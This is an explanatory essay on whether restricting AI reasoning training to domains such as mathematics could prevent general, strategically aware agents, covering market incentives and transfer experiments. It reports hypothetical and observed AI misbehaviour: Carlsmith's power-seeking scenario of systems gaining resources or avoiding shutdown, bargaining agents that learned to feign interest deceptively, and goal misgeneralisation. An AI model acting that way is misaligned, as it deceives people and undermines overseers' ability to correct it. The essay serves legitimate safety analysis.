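# Whether AI developers could keep reasoning training narrow for safety while the market rewards general agents

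## What domain-bound training is and what it is meant to prevent

Domain-bound training is a policy under which a developer trains an AI model to reason or act as an agent using only tasks from a stated domain, such as mathematics, or using tasks that exclude one stated domain. The aim is a model that does excellent work inside its domain without becoming a competent planner across the whole world.

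A developer could train two copies of the same language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, in different ways. The first copy works only on mathematics problems and is rewarded whenever its final answer is correct. The second repairs broken software, searches websites for the cheapest flat, fills in expense reports and bargains with a counterpart who wants something different. Both practise working through a problem step by step, but only the second practises carrying out a plan that involves tools, records and other people. It also earns more reward in bargaining when it has an accurate picture of what the other party wants and believes. The philosopher Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, cites a 2017 experiment in which bargaining agents learned to feign interest in a worthless item so that they could later give it up as a "compromise", although nobody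 had designed them to do so.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a less extreme version of this pair, within a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Several of the models started from the same seven-billion-parameter model and were then trained on mathematics alone, code alone, following precise instructions alone, or a mixture. None of this training covered browsing or bargaining, so the models can show whether training on mathematics affects how they write code, but much less about whether it affects how they deal with people.

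### How developers train a language model

Pretraining comes first and usually takes most of the time. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a stretch of text, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, to make the right token a little more likely. The result is called a base model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 independent experts, describes base models as having a broad base of information and contextual understanding. Pretraining for the Olmo 3 base models used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code. Their makers then added a shorter stage, midtraining, with 100 billion tokens heavy in mathematics and code, and included worked reasoning to prepare the models for later training.

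The later stages are called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate worked solutions. Many developers follow this with preference tuning, which trains the model towards answers people prefer. Next comes reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts tasks itself and training reinforces the attempts whose answers pass an automatic check. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of such training, says that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste and RL with verifiable rewards teaches judgement. Preference tuning uses a learned judge to score answers, while RL with verifiable rewards uses a program, such as a unit test. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on the model of that name, gives a practical reason for preferring a program. Every prompt in the model's RL data has an unambiguous check,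 so the developers never had to train a separate judge whose errors could overwhelm the training signal.

A common RL method compares a model's attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. In the simplest version, each attempt counts as its score minus that average, so right attempts count +0.75 and wrong ones −0.25. The update then makes right attempts more likely and wrong ones less likely. If all eight fail, every attempt counts zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that several wanted tasks a model already solves at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time, or once in 64 or 128 tries. This kind of RL therefore depends on earlier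 training stages to make the model able to solve a problem occasionally.

Most mathematics problems need only a question and a known answer, but other tasks need a simulated setting in which the model can act. Barber and Denain describe a software repository with a failing test, an imitation of Airbnb in which the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for given dates, and an imitation of Excel in which it must build a table of revenue by region. An environment here means the simulated setting, the tools and the grader together, since developers build and buy them as a package. A general agent is a model that can plan and act over many steps, with tools, across many such kinds of task.

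Developers also save successful runs from environments and train models to imitate them. If a rule banned RL on office software but allowed imitation of recorded office work, models could still learn the excluded skill through SFT. The definition at the start therefore covers practice in general, not just RL.

The order of the stages limits what any such rule can do. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, pretraining and the stages attached to it took about 47 of 56 days, while SFT, preference tuning and RL together took about nine (the team later ran RL for another 21 days on fewer chips). Models also get broad training between pretraining and RL. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes an RL sequence that opens with mathematics and puzzles, but the SFT before it had already mixed chat, code, mathematics and examples of tool use. *ZGCM-1* (2026), on another open model, describes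 the same order, with general and agentic examples followed by RL that improves results on single-domain tasks such as mathematics and code.

For a language model, domain-bound training restricts only what developers add after pretraining. A model whose RL covered only mathematics was still pretrained on text about elections, fraud, computer security and the companies that build AI. Carlsmith noted in 2021 that training on large collections of internet text seems poorly suited to limiting what a system understands about its strategic situation.

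### The worry behind the policy

Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that have all of three properties. The first is advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. The second is agentic planning, which means that the system has objectives, uses a model of the world to plan how to reach them, and acts on the plan. The third is strategic awareness, which means that its models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over humans and its surroundings. As a rough test of this, Carlsmith asks whether the system could answer questions like "what would happen if I had access to more computing power" about as well as a human can, and whether it uses the same models when it plans.

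The combination is dangerous because power is useful for nearly any objective. Training may leave a system with an objective slightly different from the one its designers intended. If the system plans well and understands its situation, it can work out that gaining resources or avoiding being switched off would help it achieve that objective. AlphaGo, the Go program, plans extremely well, but it models only the game, so its plans can't involve its operators. In April 2021, Carlsmith estimated a roughly 5 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe by this route before 2070. A year later he raised the estimate to more than 10 per cent. He calls both estimates rough and subjective.

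Two of his clarifications apply directly to language models. A model that writes out a business plan on request is not planning in his sense, because it does not choose its words to achieve the plan's goal. And a model with a sophisticated understanding of human institutions still lacks strategic awareness unless it uses that understanding to make its own plans. Domain-bound training of a language model depends on this difference between having knowledge and planning with it. The training cannot remove what the base model has learned from its reading, so it leaves out the practice that might teach the model to use that knowledge in long plans.

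The policy's safety margin is how far the system then falls short of broad planning ability. The size of that margin is uncertain even in theory. Carlsmith allows that optimising a system hard enough for a task like text prediction could by itself produce internal planning based on a broad model of the world, and that the designers might not be able to tell.

Carlsmith mostly discusses a modest target he calls practical alignment. A system meets it if, on the inputs it will actually receive, it never misbehaves because of a fault in its objectives. Developers can pursue this by shaping the system's objectives, limiting its capabilities, or controlling its circumstances. Limiting capabilities helps because people can more easily anticipate and correct a weaker system. Power would also be harder for such a system to get and use, so it would have more reason to cooperate.

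Domain-bound training could fit into this scheme in two ways. It might stop agentic planning and strategic awareness from developing at all, or it might leave a planner that understands power but is good at only one kind of work. Carlsmith discusses the second outcome as specialisation and sees advantages and drawbacks on each side. Specialisation protects people only if the developer chooses the domain well, since a specialist in hacking or in designing viruses would be dangerous even if it could do little else. Carlsmith also warns that developers will have strong incentives to scale up their best systems, so any method of this type will go out of date if it cannot keep pace.

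### Four things people call narrow

Carlsmith complains in a footnote that the phrase "narrow AI" makes it too easy to confuse a system's ability to learn tasks with its ability to perform them. In discussions of this policy, "narrow" can describe at least four things, any of which can be narrow while the others are broad: the training tasks, the resulting competence, the system's goals, and its deployment.

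Pretraining is a narrow task in that the model only predicts the next token, yet it produces very broad competence. A training task with a single form therefore doesn't imply narrow competence. This does not prove that RL on mathematics would also produce broad competence, because pretraining text covers nearly every subject, unlike a set of mathematics problems. Varied training can also produce narrow competence. For example, a small model might practise in a dozen environments and become reliable only with spreadsheets.

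A system's narrow competence also doesn't determine its goals. Carlsmith imagines a system skilled at one kind of scientific research but poor at hacking, persuasion, investing and military strategy. That description doesn't specify how far ahead the system plans or what its final goals are. Its owner could rent it out to every laboratory in the world.

As an example of a broadly competent system with a narrow goal, Carlsmith imagines training agents to collect bananas in a complicated environment where success requires understanding humans. The agents might model people very accurately but care about little except bananas. Training on a narrow task also does not guarantee that a system learns the intended goal. In an example Carlsmith takes from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, a developer trains a system to find the exit of a maze, and a green arrow marks the exit in every training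 maze. The system may learn to look for green arrows instead, and would then go to the arrow in a new maze where it no longer marks the exit.

Narrow deployment is the most common of the four in business. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a company that builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's general-purpose model. The chatbot answers questions about refunds, but the underlying model can still write malware or discuss military history if somebody gets past the restrictions. Keeping a system off the internet is a stricter measure of the same type, since it limits what the system can reach without changing its abilities. Carlsmith's later essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* likewise treats an AI's motivations and the options open to it as separate problems.

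Some safety proposals limit an AI's goals and deployment but leave its competence broad. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) separate intelligence from affordances (the ability to act in the world) and from goal-directedness. Their "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence, greatly reduce the affordances and have no goals of its own. In domain-bound training, the developer instead directly controls the training tasks and hopes that this makes the model's competence narrow, but does not control its goals or deployment.

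### Permitted domains and excluded domains

In a stricter form of the policy, the developer names the domain that is allowed. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes an early and radical version called "STEM AI". The developer would train a model purely on abstract science, engineering or mathematics, and use transparency tools to check that it was not modelling anything else. The aim was to avoid modelling humans, since a system without a good model of people is much less able to trick them.

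Hubinger raised two objections. A model that considers only its permitted subjects could still design a second model that considers others, and a system whose safety rests on not thinking about humans cannot help align AI with them. A language model also departs from the proposal before RL begins, because its pretraining text is largely by and about people. That leaves the weaker hope that the model will not get good at acting on what it has read.

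In the looser form, the developer specifies what is forbidden and trains on everything else. Something similar already happens with data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists removing examples that contain dangerous knowledge as a step developers can take before pretraining. After pretraining, the developer would similarly build no environments for forbidden areas such as persuasion or hacking, and would leave such material out of SFT.

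The two forms differ most in how they treat tasks nobody anticipated when writing the rule. A permitted domain keeps a new task out until someone argues for it, while an excluded domain lets it in until someone objects. Exclusion restricts the developer less, but it is a poor fit for Carlsmith's worry in particular. A model could learn broad planning from office work, software projects and online shopping together, so a developer can't prevent it by excluding a single subject.

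Either form also needs a fixed boundary around the domain. One supplier told Barber and Denain that coding tasks were moving from simple bug fixes towards the full range of a software engineer's work, with a code host, a project tracker and an editor. A developer could call both kinds of task "code", though the second already looks much like general office work.

### Three questions for the evidence

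Researchers study whether narrow training yields narrow competence by measuring transfer, the change in performance in one domain that training in another domain causes. Transfer can be positive, zero or negative, and negative transfer is called interference. If RL on mathematics raises a model's mathematics score by 20 points and its coding score by 5, the transfer gap is 15 points. The policy needs such gaps, but a gap in test scores does not establish a safety margin, because a coding test measures neither planning across many settings nor strategic awareness. If skills transfer freely, the other two questions hardly matter.

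Developers might not keep to the policy, because they would have to limit reasoning training to mathematics, or leave out a domain, while customers may be willing to pay for agents that work in every domain and rivals may be willing to build them.

The most direct way to close any margin is mixed training, which means RL on tasks from several domains in one run. A developer can also train separate specialists and combine them afterwards. Each specialist usually starts from a general base model and gets further training in one domain. Merging averages the specialists' weights, while distillation trains a single model to reproduce the outputs of several models, or of one stronger model. Distillation can require very little data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from state-of-the-art systems.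 Where a developer publishes a model's weights, as the Allen Institute does, anyone with enough computing power can train the model in the missing domain.

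## Whether incentives favour narrow or general systems

Adding a missing domain costs money, so a developer will do it only if it expects the broader system to earn more than the narrow one. Before language models could do much, people debated whether broader systems would earn more, mostly from general considerations such as how firms divide labour, what customers want and how machine learning works. The prices developers pay for training tasks, and the prices they charge, are separate evidence.

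Developers could have an incentive to build general systems even if no customer cared about generality. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* gives the example of tables. If people pay well for tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables, even though buyers would be just as happy with fireproof ones. Similarly, even if customers don't pay for generality itself, it may come with the cheapest way of making what they do pay for. To compete, narrow systems would therefore have to be cheap to make as well as good at their tasks.

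### The case for specialists

Automating many jobs does not require one system that can do them all. Carlsmith uses the researcher Ben Garfinkel's example of the iPhone, whose torch, camera and speakers are all worse than the best stand-alone ones because designers can optimise a stand-alone device for a single job. Firms divide labour for similar reasons, and developers can probably tailor an AI system to a task far more closely than an employer can tailor a person. Carlsmith wrote in 2021 that many valuable tasks, such as translating text or classifying proteins, did not seem to need any planning. He also thought that a system skilled at one kind of scientific research would be about as useful for curing cancer as a general one, and much less dangerous.

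*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a model called Comprehensive AI Services, in which general intelligence comes from a large collection of AI services that each perform some task. Developing new services is itself one of the services, so the collection can grow to cover nearly everything without anybody building a single agent that does it all. In a talk at EA Global (2018), Drexler explained that "comprehensive" in his term corresponds to "general" in "artificial general intelligence". Agents still exist in this model, as one kind of product among many.

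Drexler argues in several chapters on incentives that general agents offer no compelling value, that the best way to develop broad abilities is to combine well-focused ones, and that competition gives little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI systems. His example of a safe service, even at superhuman quality, is translation. A translation system benefits from broad knowledge of the world but only translates. Domain-bound training is meant to get similarly narrow behaviour from a model with very broad pretraining.

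Carlsmith was not persuaded that this removes the demand for agents. He points out that many of Drexler's arguments concern agents with unbounded goals or the ability to improve themselves, but a planner with a good model of its surroundings could be useful without either. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed Drexler's model with him several times, was sceptical of many of its conclusions in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). Later events also count against Drexler's expectation that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. He wrote before GPT-3, a single model that could translate, answer questions and do basic arithmetic, and the cheapest translation service may now be a system that can also do many other tasks.

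*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Bengio and colleagues, suggests several ways to make an agent less dangerous: restricting its knowledge to one field, restricting its possible actions, letting it plan only a short way ahead, or adding a trustworthy AI that blocks its dangerous actions. Restricting an agent's knowledge goes further than limiting its reasoning training to one domain. The paper also describes the leading companies as moving in the opposite direction, towards agents that plan and act across almost all human tasks.

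In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that specialised AI systems will outperform general ones. They start from the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method beats any other on average across every possible problem, so a method does well on some problems only because it suits them. They add that a system with finite resources has less to devote to each task as the number of tasks grows, and that training on one task can damage performance on another. Planning also gets much harder when a system must be ready for any environment and any goal. Their main real example is AlphaFold, which became far better than earlier systems at predicting protein structures because its designers built and trained it for that task. They doubt that an AI that also had to fold laundry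 would predict those structures as well.

The theorem is less conclusive than it seems because it averages over all possible problems, most of which have no pattern and no commercial value. The jobs customers pay for have a lot in common. For example, an agent that books travel and one that files expenses both have to read instructions, operate web pages and keep track of unfinished steps. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. The dispute is therefore about how much training in one commercially valuable domain helps or harms performance in another. Proteins and laundry are an extreme example because the two domains have so little in common.

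A general model could also keep up with narrow systems by specialising internally. Some large models already send each query to a different subset of their weights, which gives them part of the benefit of specialisation, but for safety purposes such a model is still one general system.

Goldfeder and colleagues want developers to aim for a system that can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and would judge it by how quickly it learns. They expect it to need generic knowledge and an internal model of the world that supports planning. Such a specialist would have only a small safety margin, because it could quickly learn a domain it lacked. They argue for specialised performance, and citing them in favour of keeping systems narrow would be a mistake.

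Some buyers may have reasons to want simpler systems. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, stress the industrial value of specialised systems and draw on arguments from computer security, the robustness of machine learning, social science and cultural evolution. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) suggests that many safety-critical users should avoid general-purpose AI and build less complex models, to which engineers can apply established safety methods. Older narrow AI already has large markets in medicine, advertising and banking, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). But that report counts a system as general-purpose even if it runs on a specialised model, provided the developer derived that model from a general one. The mathematics-only and code-only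 Olmo 3 models would both count as general-purpose under this definition.

### What one general system offers

Carlsmith lists four benefits of generality. Employers value people with broad skills, general systems respond better when tasks change, one system can be cheaper to create and store than many, and a single system avoids the trouble of coordinating several. A set of specialised systems could provide some of these benefits more easily than the rest.

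The argument from demand for broad skills is the least convincing of the four. Carlsmith's examples include chief executives, generals and personal assistants. Such people are valuable partly because human skills are hard to separate and recombine. A firm cannot attach one employee's legal knowledge to another's feel for the market, but it can do something like that with software. Carlsmith also observes that farmers have quite general skills, and that automated farming need not involve robot farmers. Having one mind weigh the legal, financial and personal sides of a decision together would still be valuable, but that is an argument about coordination.

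Flexibility is a more serious advantage of general systems. A factory owner does not want to buy new robots every time the product changes, and a company that relies on specialist systems must wait for a new one whenever a job moves outside the old domain. Fast, cheap retraining would remove most of this disadvantage, but also most of the protection that narrow training provides, because anyone who could quickly retrain a specialist for a harmless new job could do the same for a domain that the policy excludes.

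Phones show how the cost of creating and storing separate products can favour general systems. People carry an iPhone instead of a separate torch, camera and microphone, even though each part is worse than the best version of it. Unlike those devices, specialist language models can all start from the same base model. Since pretraining usually takes most of the time, ten specialists could share most of the expense. The developer would still have to build and test ten products, and keep ten models running even when customers were using only three. One general system is probably cheaper, but the difference looks modest compared with the cost of pretraining.

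Coordination is the main difficulty for a set of specialised systems. Carlsmith's example is an assistant that handles email, scheduling, travel and research, which most people would prefer to four assistants that each handle one. Specialised systems can do the same job if something passes work between them, but the combined system may then behave like a general agent.

Training a general system first may also be the most efficient way to build a specialised one. Ngo's 2020 essay *AGI safety from first principles* contrasts training systems task by task with training a general learner that can then pick up new tasks from little data. Carlsmith draws on this contrast and gives designing a good railway system and running a company as examples of work that would be hard to learn directly. A developer can't have a model build thousands of railways and reward the good ones, but might instead train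 it broadly where practice is plentiful and adapt it afterwards. Carlsmith adds that the resulting agents could still be quite specialised.

Carlsmith's evidence is GPT-3, which learned broadly by predicting text and was then trained further on tasks such as coding. A policy of domain-bound training allows that sequence. Ngo's argument therefore counts against the policy only where text prediction followed by training in one domain would not be enough for the job, as might be true of the railway.

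The writer Gwern Branwen makes a different argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, he claims that customers want results and treat advice as a poor substitute. Google Maps users would rather be at their destination without driving than get directions, and an investor would rather have the profits than excellent advice about which stock to buy. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but says "the pressure will always be there".

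That argument supports agency, which is separate from breadth. A self-driving car delivers the result but operates in one domain, and Carlsmith doubts that its models of the world are broad enough for strategic awareness. An agent needs breadth when the result crosses domains. Arranging a work trip, for example, involves a calendar, a booking site, a payment and perhaps an awkward email to a client. Carlsmith is also wary of claims that a task must need some ability because humans use it, and he calls their track record quite poor. People might have expected driving to require a general understanding of what is going on, but the self-driving cars of 2021 managed with little of it.

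*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), describes a trend towards more general systems, from Deep Blue, which only played chess, through GPT-3 to models that handle text, images and code. Its latest example is OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that reached the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and was more accurate than people with PhDs on a test of graduate-level science. The trend does not show why developers built more general systems. They may have been meeting demand for such systems, or spreading the cost of pretraining across more customers. If cost-sharing was the main reason, a developer could keep the shared base model and still restrict the training that follows.

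The same researchers expect AI systems to do jobs that are more specialised than those of human employees, which would let a developer give each system only the permissions it needs. This is narrow deployment of a general model. A customer may find it hard to distinguish from a model trained only for that job, and the developer saves the cost of building one.

Both sides also appeal to Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that methods which make good use of more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. Shah and colleagues cite it to explain past progress. Goldfeder and colleagues accept it but say it concerns methods rather than the systems they produce. A general learning method can still produce a system that does only one thing, such as AlphaGo, so Sutton's observation gives no reason to expect the best system to be general.

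### When specialists work together

Carlsmith describes how a company could automate its chief executive without building any single model that plans on its own. One model proposes plans, and another predicts how each would affect long-term earnings. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider the plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the chosen plan into tasks for other systems. Each model looks harmless by itself, and none of them aims to raise the company's earnings. But by connecting them, the company has deliberately built a strategically aware planner, which uses a broad picture of the company's situation to make and carry out plans for raising earnings.

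A serious difficulty for domain-bound training is that it limits each model individually, while the danger may come from combining models. Shah and colleagues raise a related problem for their own approach, which puts safeguards on individual advanced models. If dangerous abilities came from several simple components working together, a bad actor could rebuild any component from scratch without its safeguards.

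Drexler disagrees that a collection of services amounts to one agent. He argues that a group of rational agents need not pursue any single goal, and that developers can make it hard for AI systems to collude. He also sees human oversight as valuable to the user, while others see it as a delay. Carlsmith agrees that people could perform some of the steps and that this may be a useful check. But he expects pressure to remove them as the systems get faster and the human becomes the slowest part. Even if a person remains, they provide little protection if they approve every plan unchanged.

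How much protection remains probably depends on what coordinates the specialists. If the coordinator is a fixed program or a human manager, the system as a whole can do only what someone has laid out in advance, and an inspector can read the messages between the parts. If it is a model that has learned through practice to divide up any goal and assign the pieces, it is a general planner, and the developer has trained it to do what the policy was supposed to exclude. A domain-bound policy that covers the specialists but exempts the coordinator would be close to useless. Commercial incentives favour the learned coordinator, for the same reason that people prefer one assistant to four.

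A single specialist can also be dangerous if it breaks into computers or, in another of Carlsmith's examples, controls automated weapons. Incentives make this worse because the skills that confer power are often ones people pay for. An excellent software engineer has many of the skills a hacker needs, and a drug designer's knowledge overlaps with a weapon designer's. A developer specialising purely for profit could well choose one of these domains.

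### Why a limit on capability can go out of date

Suppose a mathematics-only policy works perfectly for this year's models. If next year's best systems are general and much stronger, the narrow ones will no longer do the most important work, and their safety will not help much. This is Carlsmith's scaling objection to limits on capability. He asks whether developers could use success at one level of capability to find a different strategy that works at the next, and he does not conclude that such limits are worthless.

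Developers could use the safe, narrow systems for safety research, and some of that work might fit inside a permitted domain. Shah and colleagues say AI is likely to speed up implementing experiments, creating datasets and modelling rewards, and a specialist in code could plausibly help with all of them. But research on making AI more capable consists of the same tasks, and they expect safety and capabilities research to accelerate at roughly similar rates. Hubinger's objection that STEM AI could not help with alignment also applies.

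Carlsmith notes that this could also fail because the safe systems may have no adequate plan either. The developer would then need stronger systems, which might not produce one either, and this could repeat until the developer reached or passed the limit of what it could build safely. Domain-bound training could still be useful for gaining time, but its value would then depend on how long narrow systems stay competitive and what people do in the meantime.

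### A worked example with invented numbers

A developer could reasonably choose a general system that leaves society worse off, as an example with invented figures shows. The developer can sell either a set of narrow systems or one general system, which would earn it $10 billion more. The general system also carries a 1 per cent chance of a $10 trillion disaster, an expected harm of $100 billion. The developer would bear 5 per cent of that, or $5 billion, and other people would bear the rest.

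The developer builds the general system because its $10 billion in extra earnings exceeds the $5 billion of the cost that the developer would bear. If those earnings are a fair measure of the benefit, society is $90 billion worse off. Customers might value the system at more than they pay for it, but society would come out ahead only if the total benefit exceeded the total cost of $100 billion.

The developer builds a general system when the extra earnings exceed its share of the expected harm, but society gains only when they exceed all of the expected harm. In this case the extra earnings equal 10 per cent of the expected harm, so the developer would choose a narrow system if it bore more than 10 per cent of that harm.

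| Situation | Extra earnings (G) | Expected harm (H) | Developer's share (s) | Cost to developer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10bn | $100bn | 5% | $5bn | General |
| Stricter liability | $10bn | $100bn | 12% | $12bn | Narrow |
| Stricter liability and a general rival | $18bn | $40bn | 12% | $4.8bn | General |
| Smaller earnings gap | $3bn | $100bn | 5% | $5bn | Narrow |

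Liability law can raise the developer's share of the expected cost only up to a limit, because a developer worth $500 billion cannot pay more than that after a $10 trillion disaster, whatever a court orders. A 1 per cent chance of losing $500 billion is an expected cost of $5 billion, which is the 5 per cent share in the starting case. For harms this large, liability after the event may do nothing to raise the share towards the 12 per cent in the second row. The developer would have to bear the cost beforehand, for example through compulsory insurance.

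If a rival already sells a general system, a developer that stays narrow gives up the extra $10 billion and also loses, say, $8 billion of its existing sales. The rival has already created much of the danger, so a second general system adds only $40 billion of expected harm. Bearing 12 per cent of the harm was enough to keep the developer narrow before, but now it would have to bear more than 45 per cent. Society still loses from the second system, because the $8 billion only moves from one company to another. Similarly, Shah and colleagues argue that if one incautious developer races ahead, restraint by the others may not accomplish very much. An enforceable agreement between the two companies would restore the incentives in the second row of the table.

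Shrinking the earnings gap between general and specialist systems works without any change in the law. If good specialist systems could capture most of the value, so that going general was worth only $3 billion more, the developer would stay narrow out of self-interest. Whether they could do so depends partly on how well they can supply flexibility and coordination. But a rival could widen the gap again by offering a single general assistant that customers prefer for its convenience.

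The calculation also assumes that the developer knows the size of the harm, but each developer has only its own estimate, and Carlsmith warns that some will be overconfident about their systems. With stricter liability, a developer that put the expected harm at $50 billion would count its own share as $6 billion and go ahead. As more companies become able to build general systems, at least one is more likely to make this mistake.

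Carlsmith cautions against trusting this kind of model too far. Drug companies, like firms in many industries, face fierce competition and large rewards for being first, yet they have not raced to the bottom on safety. He suggests that market forces, regulation and legal liability may have raised the minimum level of safety far enough. Shah and colleagues cite airline deregulation, which brought significant economic benefits without making flying less safe. Both industries kept their safety regulators, however, so these cases are better evidence that competition and safety rules can coexist than that competition is harmless by itself.

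Companies can also bear a large part of the harm they cause. Carlsmith puts the direct cost to Boeing of the 737 MAX crashes at about $20 billion, with tens of billions more in cancelled orders. His contrasting example is climate change, where carbon emitters still do not pay the full social cost of their emissions. He finds AI more encouraging in one respect, because a large enough disaster would also harm the people who decided to release the system, perhaps immediately, whereas emitters mostly suffer little harm from climate change, and only after a long delay.

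## How far training on mathematics and code transfers in experiments

If training a model in mathematics also taught it to plan in other domains, a developer could end up with a general agent even after resisting the incentives to build one. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether this transfer happens, partly because researchers started from different models, used different tests and combined the scores differently.

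### An index of transfer

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models on three groups of benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The first group covered mathematics, and the second covered other kinds of reasoning, including programming, graduate-level science, medicine, and actions and plans (ACPBench). The third required little reasoning and covered skills such as following instructions precisely and answering questions in a conversation.

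To compare the models, they defined a Transferability Index. It starts with the gain on each benchmark as a proportion of the base model's score, and averages these relative gains within each group. Then:

Transferability Index = 100 × (average relative gain in the other group) ÷ (average relative gain in mathematics)

If training raises a model's mathematics score from 40 to 60 (a relative gain of 50 per cent) and its coding score from 30 to 33 (10 per cent), the index for coding is 20. The index would be negative if the coding score had fallen.

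Most of the models that were good at mathematics did not transfer their gains to other domains. Training method predicted transfer better than model size or design did. Models trained with RL had consistently higher indices, while models trained with SFT often scored below zero on the tasks that need little reasoning. Because the released models also differed in ways other than training method, Huan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison as well.

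In one experiment, researchers trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning (RL), and another by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked solutions from a larger Qwen model. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, scores rose from 13 per cent to 55.7 with RL and 52 with SFT. The two copies differed much more on other tasks. On a programming benchmark, RL raised the score from 29.7 to 40.6 and SFT lowered it to 21.9. On following instructions, the RL model stayed at about 70 while the SFT model fell to 42.3.

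RL on mathematics alone made the model a better programmer, which looks bad for domain-bound training. The RL model's published index for other reasoning tasks was about 80, a figure that suggests most of the benefit transferred but depends almost entirely on one benchmark, ACPBench. The base model scored 10.7 on ACPBench and the RL model scored 65.4, a relative gain of over 500 per cent, which makes up about 87 per cent of the RL model's summed relative gains in the group. Applying the index's formula to the published scores gives about 84 with ACPBench and 15 without it.

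The low starting score may not reflect a lack of ability either. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the same base model on the same benchmark and got 54.3 instead of 10.7. A difference that large probably comes from how each team ran the test, such as whether the model gave answers in a form the grader could read. Starting from 54.3 would reduce the index to about 14.

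The index is also unreliable when the gain in mathematics is small, because it divides by that gain. A third copy, which imitated solutions written without long reasoning, improved only modestly at mathematics and got worse at programming and medicine, yet its index for other reasoning was 741.5, again because of ACPBench. The published scores don't show a clear advantage for RL on this index, since the formula gives about 86 for the first SFT model, not the published 69. RL's advantage is much clearer on tasks that need little reasoning, where its index was 29 and the first SFT model's was −41.

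Huan and colleagues also examined how much each method had changed the model. When they asked for a resignation email, the RL model's tokens differed from the base model's top-ranked token in 14 places, and the SFT model's in 158. RL seems to make small, selective changes to the base model's output. That preserves the model's usefulness outside mathematics, but also whatever broad abilities the base model had.

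### Mathematics training on models of different sizes

If transfer grew with model size, researchers could learn little from small models about the large ones that developers sell. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models, an earlier generation of the same family, with RL on mathematics alone. They used models ranging from half a billion to 72 billion parameters and repeated each configuration three times.

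The models improved on mathematics problems they had not seen, from school exercises to competition questions, and the larger ones generally learned more from the same number of problems. But scores on a programming benchmark and a graduate-level science benchmark barely changed for models of any size. On logic puzzles, in which the model fills in a table of people's positions, nationalities and jobs, the larger models got worse, particularly those with 14 billion parameters.

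These are among the best results for domain-bound training. Training a 72-billion-parameter model on mathematics did not noticeably improve its code, even though it had far more capacity to generalise than a half-billion-parameter model. But the tests were small, with 164 programming tasks, 200 science questions and 200 puzzles. A score near 50 per cent on 200 questions has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, so the tests could easily have missed a gain of two or three points.

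The difference from Huan and colleagues' programming result may also arise because the two teams used different generations of Qwen and different programming tests. Another possible explanation is that Tan and colleagues limited answers to 4,096 tokens in training, which left less room for the long chains of reasoning that might be useful in several domains.

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared released models with their base models and also trained models in single domains. They found large gains on tasks similar to the training data. Gains on other tasks were inconsistent and could vanish in domains that need different patterns of reasoning.

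### The same problems, two different models

Cheng and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that transfer depends on the starting model. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, using the same RL method for 200 steps. Both models got better at mathematics. On eight of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse, although a few of those changes were tiny.

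| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Mathematics | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| CodeContests | Competitive programming | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench | Actions and plans | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
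| ToolUse | Calling a software tool in an exact format | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |

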